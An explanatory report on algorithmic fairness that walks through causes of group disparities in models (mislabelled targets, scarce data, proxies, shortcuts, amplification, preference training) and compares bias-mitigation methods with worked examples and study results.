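A model needs to do well on both difference awareness and contextual awareness. Suppose a test has 100 questions where the group matters and 100 where it doesn't. A model that always treats groups alike scores zero on difference awareness, while one that always treats them differently scores 100% on difference awareness but only 50% on contextual awareness, because half of its distinctions are unjustified.

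Models with nearly perfect scores on existing fairness benchmarks did much worse on these questions, and some methods for reducing bias made difference awareness worse. A developer that tests only for equal treatment could therefore train a model to ignore facts that users need. Sonnet 5's results on BBQ show a related problem, since a model can avoid stereotypes by not using the information it is given.

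An obvious objection is that someone has to decide which differences are legitimate. Wang and colleagues partly answer this by separating questions of fact that anyone can check, such as what the law says about the draft, from questions of value, such as whether one insult is worse than another. People disagree on questions of value, so a model's score on them partly measures agreement with whoever wrote the answers. Developers might also excuse a stereotype as awareness of real differences.

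The medical and hobby tests show that it can be hard to decide which differences count as bias. A doctor should consider pregnancy when a woman of 30 has abdominal pain, so it would be a mistake to count this as bias in a name-swap test. Suggesting yoga because a voice sounds female is harder to defend, even if yoga is more popular among women, because the speaker has said nothing about her interests and the model could reply with a question. Before running the test, a tester can list the differences that the task justifies, then count only the others as bias.

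## Finding the cause of a disparity

Suppose a hospital finds that its X-ray model misses disease more often in women than in men. The recorded diagnoses used as labels may be inaccurate for women, the training set may include too few women, or the model may be using something in the images other than the lungs. Each cause needs a different remedy. To identify the cause, an investigator usually changes one thing and measures whether the gap changes. The investigator checks the labels first because nearly every other check uses them to count errors.

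### Labels that measure the wrong thing

A model learns to predict the labels in its training data. If those labels differ from what users want to know, and differ more for one group than for another, even a model that predicts them accurately will be biased.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found this problem in a commercial program that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as a dedicated nurse and more appointments. The program was meant to find the patients with the greatest needs, but its training label was the cost of each patient's care.

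The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Yet patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs, whatever their race. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Costs were similar despite the difference in health because Black patients generated about $1,800 a year less in costs than White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, transport problems and distrust of doctors contribute to this gap. An accurate forecast of cost therefore understated Black patients' needs, even though the developer had left race out of the inputs.

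To test whether the label was responsible, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, changing only what each one predicted. They then looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

| Training label | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in top 3% | Black share of top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
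| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three labels are plausible measures of need, and the models differ only modestly in what they capture, but the Black share nearly doubles from the first label to the last. If the main problem had been a shortage of Black patients in the data, changing the label would not have had such a large effect.

Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. This evidence matters because the number of conditions could also be a biased measure, since people who rarely see a doctor get fewer diagnoses. A stronger objection is that the care programme partly aims to save money, which makes cost a reasonable target. Still, the developer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, and a trial label that combined cost with health reduced the excess illness among Black patients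 at the same score by 84%.

### Too few examples

Training minimises average error, so a small group has little influence on the result. Suppose a simple model detects a disease from one blood measurement and must use the same cut-off for everyone. Sick people in group B have higher readings than sick people in group A, so the best cut-off differs between the groups:

| Cut-off | Error in A | Error in B | Average if B is 5% of the data | Average if B is 50% |
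|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for A | 4% | 30% | 5.3% | 17% |
| Compromise | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Best for B | 30% | 4% | 28.7% | 17% |

When B makes up 5% of the data, the first cut-off has by far the lowest average error, so training selects it and the model gets 30% of B wrong. Training would select the compromise only if B made up more than 23% of the data.

A neural network can avoid this trade-off by learning a different rule for each group, if the inputs indicate each person's group. But of 10,000 examples, only 500 would come from group B. A network can fit 500 examples almost perfectly by learning accidental patterns that don't hold for new people.

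An investigator can distinguish these two problems by comparing the model's error rate on the members of B it was trained on with its error rate on new members of B. If both are high, training has probably reduced the average error at B's expense. If only the error rate on new members is high, the model was trained on too few examples from B. In either case, adding more people from B to the training data should reduce the error. If a model trained on plenty of people from B alone still does badly, the cause is more likely to be faulty labels or poor inputs, such as underexposed photos.

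A shortage of training examples may explain some disparities, but it can't explain all of them. *Debiasing Methods for Fairer Neural Models in Vision and Language Research* (Parraga, More and colleagues, 2022) names two widely used face datasets, IJB-A and Adience, that represent gender and skin colour poorly. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) describes two large public collections of chest X-rays in which women make up 48% and 41% of patients. Yet the networks that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained on public X-ray collections missed disease more often in women.

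### Proxies, and why deleting race fails

Deleting the race column does not stop a model from using race if other inputs carry the same information. Suppose a lender has approved 60% of applicants in group A and 40% of equally good applicants in group B. The groups are the same size, and 80% of A live in the north of the city while 80% of B live in the south. A model that sees only the address learns an approval rate of 56% for the north and 44% for the south. Its average approval rate is then 53.6% for A and 46.4% for B, so about 7 points of the original 20-point gap remain. If several inputs together correctly identify the group of 95% of applicants, about 16 points remain.

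Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* that most data about people bear traces of earlier unfairness, so a developer who wants to remove every trace may have to discard nearly all the data.

Medical images can contain unexpected proxies for race. Radiologists generally believe that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a network gives a higher score to a random member of a group than to a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On X-rays from hospitals whose data was not used in training, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99.

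The researchers then tried to find out what the networks were using to predict race. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the mix of diseases gave 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. The networks could still predict race after the researchers removed the brightest parts of the image, which show bone, and even after they filtered the images so heavily that the team's radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. Race is not a separate field that can be deleted from an X-ray, and Banerjee and colleagues could suppress the signal only by degrading the images until they were probably useless for diagnosis.

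Networks trained for other purposes can also contain information about race. Banerjee and colleagues trained a network only to detect disease, then froze all but its last layer and replaced that layer with one trained to predict race, a method called probing. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86.

A probe can show that a network contains information about race, but not that its diagnoses depend on that information. Testing for dependence requires changing the group signal and observing the output, which is difficult with an X-ray but easy with text. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) did this with language models that recommend job candidates. Inclusive language in the job advert gave non-White candidates an advantage, while language about cultural fit put them at a disadvantage. Tests without the explicit demographic label suggested that these effects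 depended on the label rather than on some other difference between the candidates. In a case like this, removing the label would help. If the gap had remained without the label, a proxy would have been the likelier explanation.

Proxies are stronger in some settings than in others. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but race much less accurately.

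### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that goes along with the right answer in the training data but has no reliable connection to it elsewhere. It need not reveal anyone's group. Suppose a hospital has X-rays of 500 sick and 500 healthy people. Nurses used a portable scanner at the bedside for 475 of the sick and only 25 of the healthy, and everyone else walked to a fixed scanner. A network that recognises the scanner and ignores the lungs produces these results:

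| | Patients | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, portable scanner | 475 | 100% |
| Healthy, fixed scanner | 475 | 100% |
| Sick, fixed scanner | 25 | 0% |
| Healthy, portable scanner | 25 | 0% |
| All | 1,000 | 95% |

The network's average performance is excellent, but its worst-group performance is zero. If poorer patients mostly go to a clinic that has only a fixed scanner, for example, the network would miss nearly all of their disease, creating a disparity between protected groups. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* cites a real model that predicted strokes partly from accidental injuries, sinus infections and colon cancer screening. These are mostly signs that someone uses a lot of healthcare, so the model may work badly for people who rarely see a doctor.

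An investigator can look for a shortcut by hiding a suspicious feature and testing the model again. Gichoya's team worried that their networks might be relying on a hospital's markers at the edge of the X-ray, so they divided each image into nine squares and blanked out one at a time. The AUC for distinguishing White patients from others stayed at 0.90 or 0.91 whichever square was missing, so no single marker could explain the result.

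Testing the network at another hospital can also help reveal a shortcut, which often works only where the network learned it. In the heart ultrasound study, predictions of age and sex remained accurate at a second institution, but predictions of race did not. The researchers concluded that the networks had predicted race from other traits that were more common in some racial groups in their data. Accuracy can also drop at a new hospital because the patients or equipment differ, so a drop does not prove that the network used a shortcut.

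### Amplification

A model's outputs can be more skewed than its training data, because exaggerating a skew sometimes reduces error. Suppose a captioning program must label each person cooking as a man or a woman, and 70% of the cooks in its training photos are women. In 40% of the photos, the person is clearly visible and the program is always right. In the rest, the cook is turned away or out of focus. Guessing "woman" every time is right for 70% of these unclear photos. Randomly guessing "woman" 70% of the time and "man" 30% of the time would be right for only 58%. Training therefore favours always guessing "woman" when the photo is unclear, and the program labels 88% of all cooks as women.

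Testing whether a model amplifies a bias requires comparing its outputs with its training data rather than with the real world. Bloomberg found that women were much rarer in Stable Diffusion's images of judges than among American judges, but this does not establish amplification, because online photos captioned "judge" may also show very few women. Until recently, nobody had counted the people in the enormous collections of images used to train these models.

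### Web-scale data and its filters

LAION-400M is a public collection of 400 million images and captions from the web. Developers have used it to train image generators and CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to label the apparent gender and race of nearly 200 million people in the images. Men, and people who looked Black or Middle Eastern, appeared with crime-related content more often than expected.

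They then tested whether these patterns carried over to models. A linear formula based on how often each gender appears with particular words predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. Much of the bias therefore follows from the data. The models may still have amplified the imbalances in the data, because a model that doubled every imbalance would also fit a straight line perfectly. The unexplained part could come from amplification, indirect associations or mistakes in the labels.

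The race labels are less certain than the gender labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the classifier's agreement with two human annotators averaged 0.64, and the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.65. People often disagree about a stranger's race, so no classifier could match the annotators much more closely.

Filtering can alter a dataset before training. LAION's creators discarded pairs whose image and caption did not seem to match, along with duplicates and low-quality items. If such a filter works less well for one group, it will remove a larger share of that group's images. Suppose group A makes up 90% of the raw images and group B 10%, and the filter keeps 60% of A's images and 40% of B's. B's share of the dataset then falls to 6.9%. An investigator can detect this by counting each group before and after the filter, but only if the developer kept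 the discarded data.

Collecting more web data does not necessarily reduce bias. Girrbach and colleagues cite two studies that found more bias in models trained on a later LAION collection of two billion pairs than in models trained on the smaller one.

### Training on human preferences

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of which answers are better. Name-swap studies of hiring suggested that this stage might explain why chatbots often favour women, but they could not isolate its effect.

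*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten models with versions of the same models that had received alignment training. The models were given invented candidates for 177 occupations, with each person's qualifications, sex, race and any disability stated. Across all the models with alignment training, women were 13% more likely to be selected than otherwise identical men, Black candidates were 8% more likely to be selected than White ones, and disabled candidates were 6% less likely to be selected than others. In the matched pairs, alignment training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%.

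Without the extra training, the models hardly responded to anything about a candidate, including education and experience. The training raised the weight they gave to qualifications by 235–352%. A general increase in responsiveness could therefore explain the larger disability penalty, though probably not all of the increase in the other two effects. The comparison also covers everything developers did after the first stage, so it does not isolate the effect of human ratings.

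To explain why disability differed, Wang and colleagues examined the safety-related training examples for Olmo 3, the only model family in the study with fully open training data. About 4.6% mentioned disability, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. Content arguing for equal treatment was 34% less common for disability than for gender and 40% less common than for race. These differences fit their explanation, but they show only a correlation in one model family. A stronger test would be to retrain the model with more examples about disability and see whether the penalty shrinks.

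### Learning from experience

A model can also develop a bias while it is in use, without any biased data. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022) links false stereotypes in people to how they explore their options. Someone who has a good experience with one group keeps choosing it and never learns that the others are just as good.

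*Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives language models a hiring game from this line of research. The model advises a fictional city on filling 40 vacancies. For each one, it chooses a candidate from one of four invented groups (Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki) and is told immediately whether that person succeeded. It earns a point for every success. The model is not told that every candidate has a 90% chance of success in every job.

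The jobs fall into four classes, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. To measure how far a model sorted the groups into different classes, the researchers used a stratification index:

SI = 2 − average over groups of H(p), where H(p) = −Σ p_j log₂ p_j

Here p_j is the share of a group's hires that went to job class j. The index is 0 if every group is spread evenly over the four classes, 1 if every group is split equally between two classes, and 2 if each group works in only one.

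| Who chose | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Leading models, average | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above zero because 40 hires rarely divide evenly. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones tended to sort more. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of the older Claude 3 Haiku. On the question-answering benchmark BBQ, by contrast, newer models usually look less biased than older ones.

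Wu and colleagues repeated the game 30 times to check whether the bias came from experience or from associations with the invented names. The group that ended up with the good jobs usually changed from run to run, about as much as it did when people played, which suggests the bias came from chance early successes. However, when Claude Sonnet 4 answered directly, its assignments were more alike across runs, so some of its high score may reflect a fixed preference for certain names or positions in the list.

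Any strategy in the game earns about 36 points out of 40, so a model loses nothing by repeating its first successful choice instead of exploring. When the researchers cut the chance of success to 10%, sorting decreased, but only two combinations of model and prompt fell below the level of random assignment. One of these used GPT-4o, and its index rose again to 0.82, close to the human level, when success rates varied realistically between jobs. In a similar game about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education reduced sorting considerably more than adding hair colour and tattoos. A recruiter's model would have a full CV, so it might sort people less than these models did.

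### Why bias recurs across domains

None of these mechanisms depends on the subject matter. The formula for average error is the same whether the examples are X-rays or mortgage applications, and a training program processes biased labels the same way as accurate ones. Nearly every dataset about people covers some groups better than others and includes inputs that correlate with group membership. Systems built by different developers for different purposes can therefore develop similar disparities for the same reasons.

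By this argument, gaps will be common, but which group loses depends on whose data are scarce and whose records are least accurate. The same groups often do badly in different fields because the same history, such as unequal access to doctors and jobs, affected the records in each. Without such a history, which group loses can be arbitrary, as it was for the Tufa and the Weki. A model's bias can also be the opposite of the historical one. In past experiments, human employers favoured White candidates over equally qualified Black ones, but the models that Wang and colleagues tested mostly favoured Black candidates, and the extra training strengthened that bias.

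With so many possible causes, an investigator can find an explanation for any gap. The argument is more useful if it also identifies where gaps should be small. Wrong labels do little harm to fairness if they are equally wrong for everyone. Having few examples of a group matters less if the same rule works for all groups. A proxy for race can transmit little bias if it carries little information about race, as in the heart ultrasound videos. Investigators can test these conditions before measuring the disparity.

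Some gaps have also shrunk quickly. Microsoft had removed most of its errors on darker-skinned women by its next audit, so a gap with a general cause need not be permanent. Other gaps have causes specific to one technology. In face recognition, for example, poor lighting and badly placed cameras cause many missed matches. More varied training data might help a network handle dark photos, but a better camera solves the problem directly.

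Some disparities follow real differences in the outcome. Parraga and colleagues discuss a standard dataset in which men earn more than women partly because they work longer hours, and they regard hours as a legitimate explanation. An investigator can check this by comparing men and women who work the same hours. If the gap disappears, hours account for it statistically. But some women may work fewer hours because employers refused them full-time jobs or because they do most of the childcare. Adjusting for hours would then hide part of the unfairness the investigator set out to measure.

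## Reducing bias and what each method achieves

A developer who has traced a disparity to a likely cause can change the data before training, the training itself, or the model's outputs afterwards. With a language model, the developer can also change the prompt or the model's internal calculations. Many of these methods can shrink the gap between two groups without helping either one, so a developer has to check the results for each group as well as the gap.

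### Changing the data

Collecting more data is the obvious remedy when a model was trained on too few people from a group, but researchers rarely study it. *Data-Centric Algorithmic Fairness* (Deck, Zipperling and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 studies of data-level methods and found only six on acquiring new data. The rest reworked existing datasets, which costs less but can't supply information that nobody recorded.

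Balancing the training data gives a small group more influence on training. The developer either repeats that group's examples, which adds no new information, or discards some of the larger group's examples, which wastes information.

Reweighting keeps every example once but multiplies its penalty in the loss function. A standard weight is

w = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome)

Each weight is how common a combination of group and outcome would be if the two were unrelated, divided by how common it actually is. In the lending example, half of the 2,000 applicants are in group B, 45% of all applicants would repay, and 15% of all applicants are in B and would repay. The weight for applicants in B who would repay is therefore 0.5 × 0.45 / 0.15, or 1.5.

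| | Applicants | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, would repay | 600 | 0.75 | 450 |
| A, would default | 400 | 1.375 | 550 |
| B, would repay | 300 | 1.5 | 450 |
| B, would default | 700 | 0.786 | 550 |

Both groups now have a weighted base rate of 45%, so membership of B no longer predicts default in the weighted training data. Weighting makes sense if the recorded gap comes from biased records. If the gap is real, the model will underestimate the risk of lending to B and overestimate it for A. Some developers go further and change the recorded outcomes, a technique Deck and colleagues trace to Kamiran and Calders.

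Augmentation trains the network on altered copies of the training examples. RandAugment, a common version for images, applies random changes such as rotating a photo or adjusting its brightness. The label stays the same, so the network has to learn features that remain after the changes. RandAugment doesn't require information about anyone's group, but it can't add people who look unlike those in the original photos.

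### Changing the training

A fairness constraint often takes the form of a penalty for the gap between groups:

loss = average error + λ × |rate in A − rate in B|

The rate can be the selection rate, the true positive rate or another measure, and λ sets the gap's weight in the loss. The lending model has an 18-point gap in selection rates. With λ at 0.5, closing that gap lowers the loss by 0.09, so the model could make up to 9 more mistakes per 100 applicants without raising the total loss.

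Adversarial training tries to remove information about the group:

1. A network turns each person's data into an internal representation and predicts the outcome from it.
2. A second network, the adversary, tries to guess the person's group from the same representation.
3. The first network receives a penalty whenever the adversary succeeds, and the two continue to train against each other. Ideally, the adversary ends up doing no better than chance.

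The method can also remove useful information. In the lending example, 600 of the 900 people who would repay are in A, so any representation that identified repayers perfectly would help the adversary predict their group. When base rates differ, removing all group information therefore makes perfect prediction impossible.

Worst-group training minimizes the highest error of any group instead of the average error. GroupDRO does this by measuring each group's error during training and giving more weight to the groups with the highest error. In the earlier blood-measurement example, ordinary training got 4% of A and 30% of B wrong. Worst-group training would choose the compromise cut-off, which gets 10% of each group wrong.

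Retraining only the last layer of a network can reduce its reliance on shortcuts, and takes less computation than retraining the whole network. The developer trains the network as usual, freezes every layer except the last, and retrains the last layer on a small dataset in which the shortcut no longer predicts the answer. For the X-ray network that recognised the scanner, this dataset would contain equal numbers of sick and healthy patients from each scanner. The method assumes that the earlier layers also detect signs of disease in the lungs, because the last layer can use only the features they supply.

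### Changing the outputs

A developer can also leave the model alone and set a separate threshold for each group:

1. Run the model on people from each group whose true outcomes are on record.
2. Calculate each group's error rates at every possible threshold.
3. Choose the thresholds that satisfy the fairness metric at the lowest cost.
4. Apply them to new people according to their group.

Suppose an X-ray model with a threshold of 0.5 finds disease in 90% of sick men and 75% of sick women. If the hospital lowers the threshold for women to 0.4, the model finds 90% of sick women too, but its false alarm rate for women rises from 10% to 18%. Among 1,000 women, 100 of them sick, the hospital finds 15 more cases and sends 72 more healthy women for follow-up. The model is no better at recognising disease in women, but the hospital misses fewer cases in exchange for more false alarms, and a false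 alarm probably does less harm than a missed case.

Separate thresholds require no retraining, so a hospital or employer can apply them to a product it bought, as long as the product reports scores. But the user must know each person's group when making the decision.

### Using group membership openly

The main argument for using group membership openly is that ignoring it rarely works, because other inputs still act as proxies for it. A network trained with a penalty on the gap in selection rates may infer each applicant's group and apply a lower standard to some applicants. Setting a separate threshold for each group has a similar effect, but anyone with access to the thresholds can see how large the adjustment is. Group membership can also be relevant to the decision, as in some medical diagnoses.

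The main argument against separate thresholds is that two people with the same score can receive different decisions because of their group. An applicant who narrowly misses the higher threshold but would have passed the lower one has an obvious complaint, and discrimination law may support it. Separate thresholds are also hard to apply because many people don't state their race and others belong to more than one group. A company that records such data could misuse it.

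These objections are weaker when a developer uses group data only to train or test a model, because the finished model can still apply one rule to everyone. Their strength also depends on whether helping one group disadvantages another. A lower threshold that finds disease in more women takes nothing from men, but if a lower hiring threshold gets one applicant the only vacancy, another applicant misses out.

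### Levelling down

Levelling down means making groups more equal by making some or all of them worse off. In the lending example, the model approves 560 people in A and 380 in B. If the lender refuses 180 of the approved applicants in A at random, both selection rates are 38% and the model satisfies demographic parity. About 154 of the 180 would have repaid, and no additional applicant in B gets a loan. Even if the lender could identify all 80 approved applicants in A who would default, it would still have to refuse 100 applicants who would have repaid.

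*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that many fairness measures lead to levelling down, which means closing the gap between groups by making the model worse for the better-served group. This happens because researchers usually define fairness as a small gap and then preserve as much accuracy as they can. Improving a model for the worse-served group may take data that the developer doesn't have, but making it worse for the other group is always possible, and either change can shrink the gap equally. For example, a model that approves people by coin toss satisfies equalized odds, because its error rates are the same for every group.

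Levelling down is sometimes defensible. If a lender has a fixed sum to lend, refusing people in A frees money for people in B. Someone may also believe that unequal treatment by a public body is wrong in itself, even if ending it helps nobody directly. But it is hard to see what anyone gains if a cancer-screening programme misses more tumours in men so that their detection rate matches women's.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* proposes "levelling up" as an alternative, which sets a minimum standard for every group. A screening programme might have to find at least 85% of cancers in both men and women. If it finds 92% in men and 78% in women, it has to improve detection in women and has no reason to worsen it in men. Someone still has to decide how many extra false alarms are acceptable in return for finding more cancers.

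### The "Fairness Without Harm" benchmark

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether 13 bias mitigation methods level down. A method fails if any group's error is higher than it would be with an ordinary model. The tests use seven image collections: four of people, two of skin conditions, and one of birds that tests for shortcuts.

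The ordinary model had to be a strong competitor, so the researchers trained many versions with different settings. They noted the best accuracy that any version reached for each group and chose the version closest to both:

distance = √((best A − accuracy A)² + (best B − accuracy B)²)

Suppose one version is 92% accurate for group A and 80% for group B, and another is 90% accurate for A and 86% for B. If 92% and 86% are the best results for each group, the first version is 6 points away from them and the second is 2, so the second is chosen. The researchers therefore took fairness into account even when choosing the "ordinary" model, because they looked at the results for both groups.

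They then tuned each fairness method and compared its accuracy for two groups with the ordinary model's. These are the results on test data for nine of the methods, as numbers of image collections:

| Method | Both groups gain | Only the worse-served group gains | Both groups lose | Only the better-served group gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Matching representations across groups (FSCL) | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
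| Adversarial removal (LAFTR) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Balancing by resampling | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Retraining the last layer (DFR) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Gap penalty (MCDP) | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Worst-group training (GroupDRO) | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Separate model for each group | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Gap penalty (GapReg) | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

When the comparison included accuracy, most of the fairness methods did not significantly beat the tuned ordinary model. The table also counts changes as small as a tenth of a percentage point. However, a comparison of this many methods on seven datasets can easily miss a modest benefit, so the result doesn't prove that the methods are useless.

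RandAugment had the best record, although it was not designed as a fairness method. In Tan and colleagues' results, it raised or preserved accuracy for the worse-served group on all seven collections, but the accuracy gap grew slightly on five of them because the other group gained more. These figures support a narrower claim than their conclusion that RandAugment made results more equal. A developer would therefore choose it if judging by worst-group performance, but might not if judging by the gap.

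The gap penalties narrowed the gaps they targeted but reduced accuracy. On a task that involved spotting wavy hair in celebrity photos, MCDP raised the demographic parity score from 67 to 93, where higher means more equal. Accuracy for the sex with the worse results fell from 84% to 77%. The method pushed the network to label equal shares of men and women as wavy-haired, even if the actual shares in the photos differed.

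The results of other methods depended heavily on the task. Adversarial removal raised worst-group accuracy from 64% to 69% at detecting whether a face was visible, but lowered the equivalent measure for one set of skin lesions from 85% to 82%. Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 84% to 89% on the bird photos, where models can use the background as a shortcut, but lowered it from 66% to 62% at recognising people's ethnicity. Tan and colleagues warn that success on the bird photos can make a method look better than it is, because simple shortcuts may be easier to remove than differences between groups of people.

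In tests of large models from 2025 or earlier that take both images and text, larger versions were generally more accurate, but size was only weakly linked to fairness. From the smallest to the largest version, the average accuracy gap rose from 3.9 to 7.3 points for LLaVA-1.6 and from 2.9 to 3.4 for Qwen2.5-VL, but fell from 10.5 to 3.2 for Gemma 3. Switching to a different model family usually made more difference than choosing a larger model.

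### A method that helped the worst-served group

*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) helps explain why fairness penalties often fail in large networks. Such a network can get almost every training example right. Both groups' training errors are then close to zero, so a penalty on the gap between them has almost nothing to correct. Reweighting has the same problem, because multiplying an error near zero by a larger weight still leaves it near zero. The gap appears only on new people, for whom accuracy depends on how well the network generalises.

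All the existing methods they tested on celebrity photos lowered accuracy for the worst-served group. Their own method worked better:

1. During training, measure each group's accuracy on photos that the network has not trained on.
2. Take photos from the group with the worst result and find similar ones with the same label.
3. Use an image generator to blend them into new faces, and add these to the training data.
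4. Repeat, since a different group may now have the worst result.

The researchers averaged results over 32 tasks, such as detecting glasses. For each task, they divided people into four groups by sex and whether they had the feature. Accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. In a test with fewer photos and only two groups, men and women, the gain was only about a quarter of a percentage point.

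Ordinary augmentation also did well here. In a separate comparison, RandAugment alone raised worst-group accuracy from 89.2% to 90.2%, and adding the generated faces raised it to 90.3%. Zietlow and colleagues advise developers who can collect new data to gather more of it from the group on which the model performs worst, then test again and repeat.

### Training and prompting language models

*Debias It Yourself* (2026) divides methods for reducing bias in language models into those that change the prompt, the model's weights, or the way the model produces an answer. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared four prompting methods with four training methods. The prompts warned the model about bias, asked it to check and revise its first answer, had it rewrite the question to remove bias, or told it to reason step by step.

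Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers. Preference training, here a method called DPO, uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In one pair about a physicist getting ready for work, the preferred continuation describes a young woman and the rejected one describes an older White man. The task vector method deliberately trains a biased copy of the model, then subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original model's weights.

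These are the shares of responses free of stereotypes for Llama 3.1, a small open model:

| Method | Ambiguous BBQ questions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 77% |
| Prompt: warn about bias | 53% | 89% |
| Prompt: check the answer | 83% | 83% |
| Prompt: rewrite the question | 96% | 79% |
| Prompt: reason step by step | 83% | 94% |
| Fine-tuning | 52% | 82% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 59% | 83% |
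| Task vector | 83% | 81% |

Prompting did better on average across the models tested. Preference training usually beat plain fine-tuning, and training on gender alone worked nearly as well as training on every kind of bias. The task vector damaged the model's general abilities, with Llama's accuracy on one reasoning test falling by 34 percentage points.

Xu and colleagues used only ambiguous questions from BBQ, listed the two people as options and told the model to choose. A model that chose at random would score about 50%, while one that always declined to answer would score 100%. Much of the improvement in BBQ scores may therefore come from models declining to choose, and without unambiguous questions, the test can't show whether they also decline when the text gives the answer. The training examples also reward answers that contradict the stereotype, which could teach a model to be biased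 in the opposite direction instead of treating people equally.

However, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, found that no prompting method consistently reduced bias across models, tasks and groups. Prompting is still the only one of these methods available to most users of commercial chatbots, so it is worth trying, but only if they test it on their own task.

### Editing what happens inside the model

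A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, and some traits correspond to a direction in that space. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used this to hide race and sex from models that screen job applicants:

1. Run the model on texts that differ in the trait, such as those with Black-associated and White-associated names, and average its internal numbers for each set.
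2. Subtract one average from the other and rescale the result to get a direction, u, of length 1.
3. Measure how far each average lies along u, and call the midpoint b.
4. While the model reads a real application, move its internal numbers, v, to that midpoint.

The last step is

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) × u

where ⟨v, u⟩ is how far v lies along the direction. If the averages for the two sets are 3 and 1, the midpoint is 2. An application at 3.4 and another at 0.7 both move to 2, so the model can no longer tell them apart along that direction. The rest of the information stays the same.

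Instructions not to discriminate worked in simple tests but failed when the researchers added realistic details about the employer. Editing the models reduced the gaps in interview rates to under 1 percentage point in most cases and under 2.5 in all. It also worked when only a college suggested the applicant's race, although the researchers had found the direction they edited using other signals of race. On a standard test of general knowledge, the edited models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

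This is stronger evidence than a better BBQ score, because the test measured decisions about people with the same qualifications. But it covered only Black and White applicants and two sexes. Editing also requires access to the model's internal numbers, and companies that rent a model usually don't have that access.

A related method edits single neurons. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, first look for words that make a model guess someone's group with confidence. They measure confidence by entropy, which for two groups is 1 if the model considers them equally likely and 0.47 if it puts them at 90% and 10%. For gender, "gentle" and "nurturing" were among the lowest-entropy words in Llama 3.1. The researchers then find the neurons near the output that contribute most to these guesses and fix them at a constant value. They report less bias in three models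 with little loss of performance.

Counterfactual decoding adjusts a model's prediction for each word as it describes an image. In *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) shift the internal representation of a photo towards another group, for example from a man to a woman, without changing the photo. The program finds the layer where the original and shifted versions differ most in their predictions for the next word, then combines their predictions, giving more weight to the more confident one. If the original gives "doctor" 70% and "nurse" 30%, the shifted version gives the reverse, and both are equally confident, each word ends up at 50%.

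On standard tests, the method reduced gender bias about occupations by an average of 61% and racial stereotypes by 48%. Mixing predictions is reasonable when a photo gives no clue to someone's job, but it could do harm when the person's sex or ethnicity matters to the answer, as it can in a medical image.

### Matching the method to the cause

Since no method works everywhere, the likely cause is a better guide than a method's average score.

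| Likely cause | Methods to try first | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The label measures the wrong thing | A better label, or reweighting if none exists | Reweighting distorts predictions if the recorded gap is real |
| Too few examples of a group | More data from that group, then augmentation | Altered copies say little about people unlike those in the data |
| Average error favours the larger group | Worst-group training or separate thresholds | The larger group may lose accuracy, and thresholds require group data |
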